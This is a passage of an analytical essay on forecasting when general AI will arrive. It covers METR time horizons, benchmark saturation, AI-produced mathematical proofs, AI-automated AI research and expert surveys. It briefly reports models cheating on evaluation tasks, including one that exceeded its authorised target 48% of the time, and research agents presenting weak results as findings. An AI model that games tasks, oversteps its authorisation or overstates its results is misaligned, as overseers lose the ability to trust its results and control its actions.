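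The rule selects the fourth-generation languages, which leads to the forecast that AI will take over part of the work. But if someone rated Fortran at 7 because agents are already in wide use, the forecast would be that AI will take over nearly all of the work. Giving the Fifth Generation project a 7, because its aims were the closest to general AI, would lead to the opposite forecast. Since three extra points on one rating can overturn the forecast, it shouldn't persuade anyone who disagrees with the ratings.

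Having several experts choose the analogies would help, but only if the organiser put the question neutrally. Green and Armstrong later applied their method to what they called the "global warming alarm movement", a description that encourages comparisons with false alarms. The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed" (Gelman (2013), *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*). Asking experts for analogies to "the AGI hype" or "the coming intelligence explosion" would also bias their choices.

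Analogies are most useful for predicting how long something will take when there are many similar cases with known durations. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was helping to design a school curriculum. His team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. He then asked a colleague to recall similar projects. About 40% of those teams had given up, and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. Forecasters of general AI have no such cases to consult because nobody has built it before.

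## Whether test scores and task lengths measure the distance

Forecasters have no past cases to consult, but they can measure how fast current systems are improving. Many forecasts that general AI will arrive soon rely on the length of the tasks AI can complete and on its scores on hard tests. Since September 2026, forecasters have also been able to cite proofs of famous mathematical problems, which nobody set as a test.

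### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, the group behind the November report on Anthropic, publishes time horizons for many leading models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it first estimates how long each task takes a human expert and then fits a curve to each model's results. The blog post *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the original study, which covered twelve models released between 2019 and 2025:

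1. METR paid people to do the tasks, with a bonus for speed or success. They failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.
2. METR took the geometric mean of the successful people's times as the length of the task. If three people took two, four and eight hours, the length was the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or four hours. A fourth person who gave up didn't count.
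3. The models tried the same tasks without a time limit and failed only by submitting wrong answers.
4. For each model, METR fitted a curve that gives the chance of success at any task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

A simple version of the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 16 hours and *β* is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a company can leave a model alone with two days of work. It doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours either, because the length refers to people's time.

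Most values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), a revision with more long tasks, and from later updates. The GPT-2 figure comes from the original study.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
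| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be somewhat too high. METR added the last value in May.

The doubling time for task lengths depends on the starting year. METR's January data give about 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute later calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also gives roughly four months.

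The blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable part of spending on computing power. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without spending much more in total, but a company that already spends half can at most double it unless the whole budget grows.

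### Where the measurements become unreliable

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because it has few tasks that long. If a set contained only five tasks longer than a day, one extra success would raise the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. Long tasks are also hard to time. Nobody can finish a 16-hour task within an eight-hour limit, so its length has to be estimated.

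Results also depend on how evaluators score cheating. In June 2026, METR published three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and didn't consider the results robust. Suppose a model solves four of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 57% if those attempts don't count. Its 50% horizon could therefore be longer or shorter than these tasks, depending on the rule. Such cheating may not be rare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test with difficult or impossible tasks in which Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time.

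Other researchers have measured horizons by testing how well models answer without first writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon on this measure between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate supports the view that progress has sped up, but it isn't comparable with METR's, and Astra is already close to saturating these tasks.

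People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so one could define the horizon as the task length at which a model stops doing better than people. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* describes a problem with this definition. If a model does better than people on short tasks but its success rate falls faster with task length, the model's curve eventually crosses the human one. The flatter the model's curve gets, the longer the tasks at which they cross. If both curves fall equally fast, they never cross and the horizon is infinite. By this account, the slope of Claude 4.5's curve had more or less caught up with that of the human curve, though the trend was noisy. The 444 billion minutes in the title are more than 800,000 years, far longer than any task anyone could use to test the curve.

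### Extending the trend to a month and a year

Suppose the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours in May 2026. It would need log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings to reach a working month of about 167 hours, and log₂(2,000/16) ≈ 7.0 to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. With *β* = 1, an 80% chance of success at either length would take two more doublings.

| Horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
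|---|---|---|---|
| One working month, 50% success | 10 months | 13.5 months | 24 months |
| One working month, 80% success | 16 months | 22 months | 38 months |
| One working year, 50% success | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| One working year, 80% success | 26 months | 36 months | 63 months |

If the length of task that AI has an even chance of completing doubles every four months, it would reach a month around the middle of 2027 and a year around September 2028. If it doubles every seven months, these dates would be about May 2028 and June 2030. The starting value matters less, because if the true horizon in May was 32 hours, the dates would be only four months earlier at the faster rate and seven at the slower.

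These dates assume that the trend continues for up to seven more doublings, nearly as many as the eight between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview. The seven-month column may be more accurate if the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicts has begun, but if AI is already speeding up its own development, even the dates in the 89-day column could be too late.

METR's task lengths are evidence about general AI only if its tasks represent other intellectual work. The original tasks were software tasks whose answers METR could mark right or wrong. An agent might learn to complete programming tasks that would take a person a year without learning to run a sales department, where feedback comes much later.

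Finally, a year-long job would have to be a longer version of a day-long one. Newman's point about agents losing their memory between tasks is a reason to doubt this. But companies rarely give one person a year-long project to do alone. If agents can divide projects into day-long parts and reliably check one another's work, AI could do much of a year-long project well before its horizon reaches a year.

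A forecaster can therefore read a doubling time from METR's data, but still has to guess what horizon general AI requires.

### How a flat line became a steep one

In the spring of 2025, one argument against a near date for general AI relied on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people can solve but language models then could not. OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 had scored at or near zero, and the best reasoning models were still below 5%. Since scores had barely risen, the argument went, several generations of larger models had brought general AI no closer.

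The scores rose within months. Google reported 45.1% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in November 2025, and OpenAI reported 52.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December.

A score that stays near zero can hide progress because a model gets no credit until it solves a whole puzzle. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a puzzle right. If it gets each step right half the time, it solves 0.1% of the puzzles. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Test designers also tend to keep the puzzles that current models fail, so a low score at release partly reflects how they chose the puzzles.

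Supporters of the argument had also said that even a perfect score would show only a small step towards general AI. The later scores are consistent with that view but contradict the claim that progress was slow.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, was even less of an obstacle. According to the AGI Society, it requires a system to explore an unfamiliar environment without written instructions, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every environment. In the Foundation's verified results, the best model scored 0.5% in March, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and Astra scored 62.7% in September.

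On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness. The first harness treats every company's models alike, while the second preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, using features that OpenAI designed. The lower score is therefore fairer for comparing models, while the higher one better shows what Astra can do with software made for it. The 37-point difference gives some support to Brockman's view that good software can make up for a model's lack of continual learning, but these environments don't require a system to keep learning for months.

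Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, rose similarly. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September 2026, Astra had reached 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the set saturated.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. These changes can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the whole set would have been less than 9% on the rest.

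One alternative is a measure with no top score. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved and had proposed using perplexity to help pace AI development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At a perplexity of ten, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity can keep falling after a test has become too easy, but nobody knows what perplexity a model would need to do a lawyer's job.

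### What a saturated test shows

A high score can mean that a model has gained a general ability or that developers have found a way to train it for one kind of test. ARC Prize cautions that saturating ARC-AGI-3 is not proof of general AI. But Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra a "meaningful step change" in how efficiently a model learns to solve new environments. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which gives his view some support.

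Astra's other scores are lower. The AGI Society lists 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A model can therefore solve nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems and still fail many practical tasks that require less expertise. These figures are from September, and OpenAI has since released a newer version of Astra.

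People who think general AI is near point out that researchers keep designing tests to expose what models lack, and models keep reaching near-maximum scores on them. Sceptics answer that these tests use tasks that a program can mark quickly, and that developers can train models on the same kind of task. On this view, harder tests would include earning money on a freelance website or completing a remote university degree. Such tests would come closer to measuring general AI, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers seldom run them.

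The AGI Society assessed Astra against a broad range of proposed tests. For Turing's imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The tests also included the ten tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage. Completing eight of them would be strong evidence that an AI system is general.

Seven of the tasks involve skills that many educated people have or could learn:

- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters;
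- do the same for a new novel;
- write short biographies without inventing facts;
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by working with a non-expert;
- convert written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The other three are a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay good enough for an Oscar and a scientific discovery good enough for a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human involvement. Since an AI must succeed at eight tasks, one that managed the first seven would still need one of these three.

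Some of the seven now look close. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video game task. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, gave an example for the last one in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview with the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year project to convert the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. In April, Buzzard laughed when someone asked whether AI would help, and months later AI did the job in 11 days. The Pulitzer and the Oscar seem further away. Mowshowitz wrote in late November that AI models were still remarkably bad at writing. A discovery in science or mathematics may therefore be the most likely eighth success.

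### The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

Seven specialists in computer-checked mathematics agree in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems". The most important claims came from OpenAI and Anthropic between September and November, and independent mathematicians have checked some of these claims much more thoroughly than others.

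On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that the equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that they stop describing a smooth flow. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on the problem, and that another model then spent 17 hours converting the proof into Lean. Over 88 hours, 10,000 agents work about 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as about 440 people work in a year. A time horizon measured on one agent doesn't capture what thousands can do together.

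De Moura says members of the Lean community ran the proof through checkers they had built themselves. People still debate whether it answers the original question. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the result as "Navier-Stokes forced blowup", which means that a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official prize problem allows such a force in a proof of breakdown, but the result doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without one.

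Mathematicians told NPR in September that they believed the proof was correct but had learned little from its 166 dense pages (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Fields Medalist Martin Hairer said everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be solved next. The AI system therefore finished a problem that people were already close to solving, which is weaker evidence of originality than an unexpected solution would be.

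In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an AI model. About 45% came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such code. Because of a sign error, OpenAI has retracted three papers that had no Lean code.

Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper's main result is right, because the code may prove something else. A Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the blog's finding that, for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. By mid-November, nobody had systematically run the necessary checks on the collection.

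**The Riemann Hypothesis.** Levent Alpoge released his and Claude's proof on 20 November, in Lean only. Hundreds of thousands of pages would have been useless to a human referee. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

1. **The statement is right.** The hypothesis says that every *s* with *ζ*(*s*) = 0, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of ½. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained this statement, and experts had vetted it.
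2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpoge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found that they were the same.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Using several checkers matters because Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in another. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

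Two mathematicians ran their own checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, reached the same result in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and by 26 November he had also checked the shortened version. Both used Claude to run the checks, but the checkers are ordinary programs that apply fixed rules.

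On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing isn't evidence of an error in the proof.

| Claim | Independent verification | What remains open |
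|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | Members of the Lean community checked the proof | Whether it answers the original question |
| 722 papers (OpenAI) | No systematic check by mid-November | Which main results are correct |
| Riemann Hypothesis (Alpoge and Claude) | The Lean and Mathlib communities, Sutherland and Rubinstein confirmed statement and proof | A complete explanation that people can follow, and formal acceptance |

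The checks show that the Riemann proof is correct, but not how original Claude's part was. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpoge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpoge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP he didn't think any human was about to find the proof.

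It is too early to say whether Claude came up with the kind of new concept that Byrnes thinks language models can't invent. Alpoge says he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation still reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements without proving them, because their proofs exist only in Lean.

The result comes close to the Nobel-level discovery on Marcus and Brundage's list, but Alpoge chose the approach and guided the work for weeks, so the work involved more than "little or no" human involvement. Mathematics also has an advantage over most work because an AI system can make thousands of attempts at a proof and use Lean to reject the bad ones, whereas a company can't try thousands of sales strategies on the same customers. The proofs are strong evidence that AI can go beyond what people have achieved where a program can check the answer, but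 much weaker evidence that it can do so in other intellectual work.

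## Whether AI that does AI research shortens the distance

A program can check some results in AI research, just as it can check a proof. A researcher who changes a training method can run it again and see whether it now needs fewer chips. If AI gets good at this kind of work, progress will speed up, and forecasts based on past rates of progress will give dates for general AI that are too late.

Few assumptions change a forecast as much as whether AI will do AI research. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded that AI will take over all of AI research and that the future after that is nearly impossible to forecast. He saw a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without people. But some observers regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools, according to a report on a July 2025 workshop at CSET,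 a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Their view is close to Karpathy's comparison with compilers.

### How the slowest work limits the gain

Suppose AI makes 80% of AI research ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Ten years of work would then take 2.8 years, because eight of those years shrink to 0.8 and the other two stay the same. Research would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the remaining two years would limit the speedup to fivefold. This is Amdahl's law, which also limits how much coding agents can speed up a software firm's work.

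| Share of the work AI speeds up | Ten years of work, if AI is ten times as fast | If AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 7.7 years | 7.4 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 2.8 years | 2 years |
| 95% | 1.5 years | 6 months |
| 99% | 1.1 years | 5 weeks |

If AI does its share of research work instantly, raising that share from 50% to 80% makes research 2.5 times as fast, while raising it from 95% to 99% makes research five times as fast. Progress at a company could therefore look ordinary until shortly before it became very rapid.

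Anthropic has already run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck. The Decoder, an AI news site, describes one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000. That would be possible only if people had to do at most 1% of the original work.

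Experiments may be hard to speed up because they take computing power however clever the researcher is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its computing power for research and development on the final training of its models, and the rest on experiments. If a company put a thousand times as many AI researchers to work on the same chips, each would have a thousandth as much computing power. Better researchers might get by with fewer or smaller experiments, but an attempt to measure this effect was inconclusive.

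The other is judging what to try. METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that METR used interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model to estimate that each further 1% speedup took very roughly 16 hours of human work. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. METR then gave six AI models a highly optimised version to improve, with a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions.

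Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that does AI research to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches clears them quickly and then stops being useful. Whether AI keeps accelerating research depends on whether each new model can reach higher than the last.

Each turn of the loop also takes time, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies as a neglected limit on runaway growth. If the first model takes 12 months of research and each model doubles the speed of research, the next ones take six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many models fit into two years. But if every model also needs three months of training that nobody can shorten, the waits are 15, 9, 6 and 4.5 months, so only two models fit into the same two years, and the wait never falls below three months.

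### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. Its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since an agent can write many unnecessary ones.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic therefore compared Claude's choices about what to do next in AI research projects with its researchers' choices. Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This is some of the best evidence that AI is improving at judgement as well as coding, though choosing the next step in a project is easier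 than choosing the project.

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", with people supervising only at a high level. Anthropic's own models rated the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Ratings that were consistently too high could hardly have made a flat trend look so steep, but outsiders can't check whether the standard stayed the same.

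The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and made no difference to the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace, but in November METR reported a rough doubling. If METR is right, Claude must also be speeding up much of the work that people still lead, or, as Tadepalli suspects, more computing power explains part of the gain.

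On 6 September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. The claim is based on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

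OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that would be $150,000 a year. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that became Astra. This spending shows that researchers find agents useful, or that their employer wants them to try agents, but it doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive.

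### Agents with unpublished research questions

Most tests of AI research give an agent a number to improve, such as training speed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested more of a researcher's job. It used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for chips, and access to the web. The researchers who wrote each original paper then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

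The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions similar to those the original authors took. They abandoned their hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as findings.

Both agents had enough time and money, and each left more than half of the model credit unspent. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats, when they needed to redesign the research.

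Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that a badly built harness caused the failures.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who had already argued that AI is a normal technology, helped run the study. Blind review also has faults. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those accepted.

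Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate from, and both models are older than Astra. The study is still the best evidence we have about the work that remains for people. Agents' poor judgement about research matters a great deal even if they do the engineering perfectly. If choosing, designing and redirecting projects takes up a fifth of the work, and people still do it at their old speed, the arithmetic above implies that research would become at most five times faster.

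### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without setting off an intelligence explosion. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and stays there, progress that would have taken ten years will take five. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding the next one slows it down.

Cunningham and colleagues work out when this would happen without any growth in staff or computing power. They call it self-sustaining acceleration, because people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from slight feedback to full automation. In simplified notation, their condition is

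*r* × *u* × *c* > 1.

- *r* is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Both have roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1.
- *u* is the proportional gain in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.
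- *c* is how many points a model gains when efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. Past models suggest 6.5.

The acceleration therefore sustains itself if *u* exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI in engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point ((ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.09). To reach the threshold, Claude would have had to make research almost 12 times as productive over those 16 points.

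The result depends heavily on uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, which a fourfold gain would exceed. But they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% per point, which is below the threshold under either estimate of efficiency growth. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the nine co-authors called their calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration. They also think *u* has been rising.

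An acceleration could also stall. Suppose a training run has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that stage free, the run would still cost half as much as before. Some better algorithms also help only in very large training runs, so a company might have to wait for more chips before it could use them. More capable AI could ease that limit by earning more revenue to buy chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* finds that this economic loop and the technical loop of AI improving AI reinforce each other.

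The most important question for general AI is whether progress spreads beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could accelerate in programming, mathematics and other easily checked work while improving slowly elsewhere. Tadepalli objects to forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 on similar grounds. But Cunningham and colleagues add that even a narrow acceleration might produce the continual learning that many sceptics say AI lacks.

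The technology writer Ramez Naam objects in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that progress has not accelerated, and he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Epoch's index partly supports him. It rose by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra, or about 16 a year, compared with a trend of 14 a year since September 2024.

Naam's objection is a good argument against the idea that an explosion was already under way that summer. But AI may still have helped by keeping the pace from falling as research became harder. Released models also reflect research done months earlier. METR's November finding is evidence against him, but it covers only one company. A similar rise in Epoch's index over the next year would be more convincing.

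### The September paper

On 28 September 2026, researchers from universities and AI companies published a joint warning, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic. The group argues that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced models, and copies of an AI researcher could add the equivalent of millions more. They cite "preliminary evidence" that this could overcome diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate.

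정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, reports an estimate by 22 authors that AI could, within two years, do most research projects that now take months. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they signed in a personal capacity and accept that hardware limits, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Their summary gives no date for general AI.

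Pachocki and Clark can see results their companies don't publish, so their support carries some weight. But the paper's summary relies on figures the companies had already announced, including Anthropic's 26%, so the paper shouldn't count as separate confirmation of them. A million AI researchers would also have to share the available chips. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues is more useful because it shows how strong the feedback must be.

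### What would settle the question

The most useful quantity to measure would be *u*, the gain in research from each improvement in AI. A company could randomly assign similar research teams to an older or a newer model and give each team the same number of chips. After several months, it could compare how much computing power each team's discoveries saved in training a model to a fixed level. By repeating this with each new model, the company could see whether the gain per point was approaching the threshold.

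Such an experiment would be expensive, and the teams with the older model would fall behind. Cunningham and colleagues suggest studying the bottlenecks more cheaply by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, adding AI researchers may achieve little too.

Outsiders can't calculate the threshold unless companies also publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. OpenAI's perplexity figures may help show whether progress is speeding up, but not whether AI or a larger supply of chips is responsible.

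Even a clear answer would apply only to AI research. To find out whether the gains extend to other intellectual work, researchers would have to test the same series of models on jobs where results are slow or hard to check, such as managing a sales team. If those scores rose as quickly as the scores in AI research, faster research would be bringing general AI closer.

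## What expert surveys and past forecasts show

Most published dates for general AI come from people's judgement. The latest median forecasts range from 2028 to 2098, and much of that spread comes from differences in the questions people were asked.

### The latest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

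The 2050 figure therefore leaves out a one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Assuming it does arrive this century, the experts gave 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance passes 50% only around 2057. These figures are rough because they combine medians from two questions. The panel also had to forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives.

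AI Impacts published its newest survey in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and the same chance for every occupation by 2098.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts a narrower milestone, the "automated coder". An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought time horizons were doubling every four months, and the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded him that an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one year instead of three. At that doubling rate, the lower requirement alone brings the forecast forward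 by about six months. By November he expected an intelligence explosion in 2027.

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer falls in the three-to-five-year range.

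| Who answered | When | How many | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | At least 264, with the superforecasters | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Included above | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
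| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | 1,580 for the whole survey | Machines can do every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Included above | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | About 1,800 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | About 1,900 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Cybernews' researchers | October 2026 | 103 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 2029–2031 |
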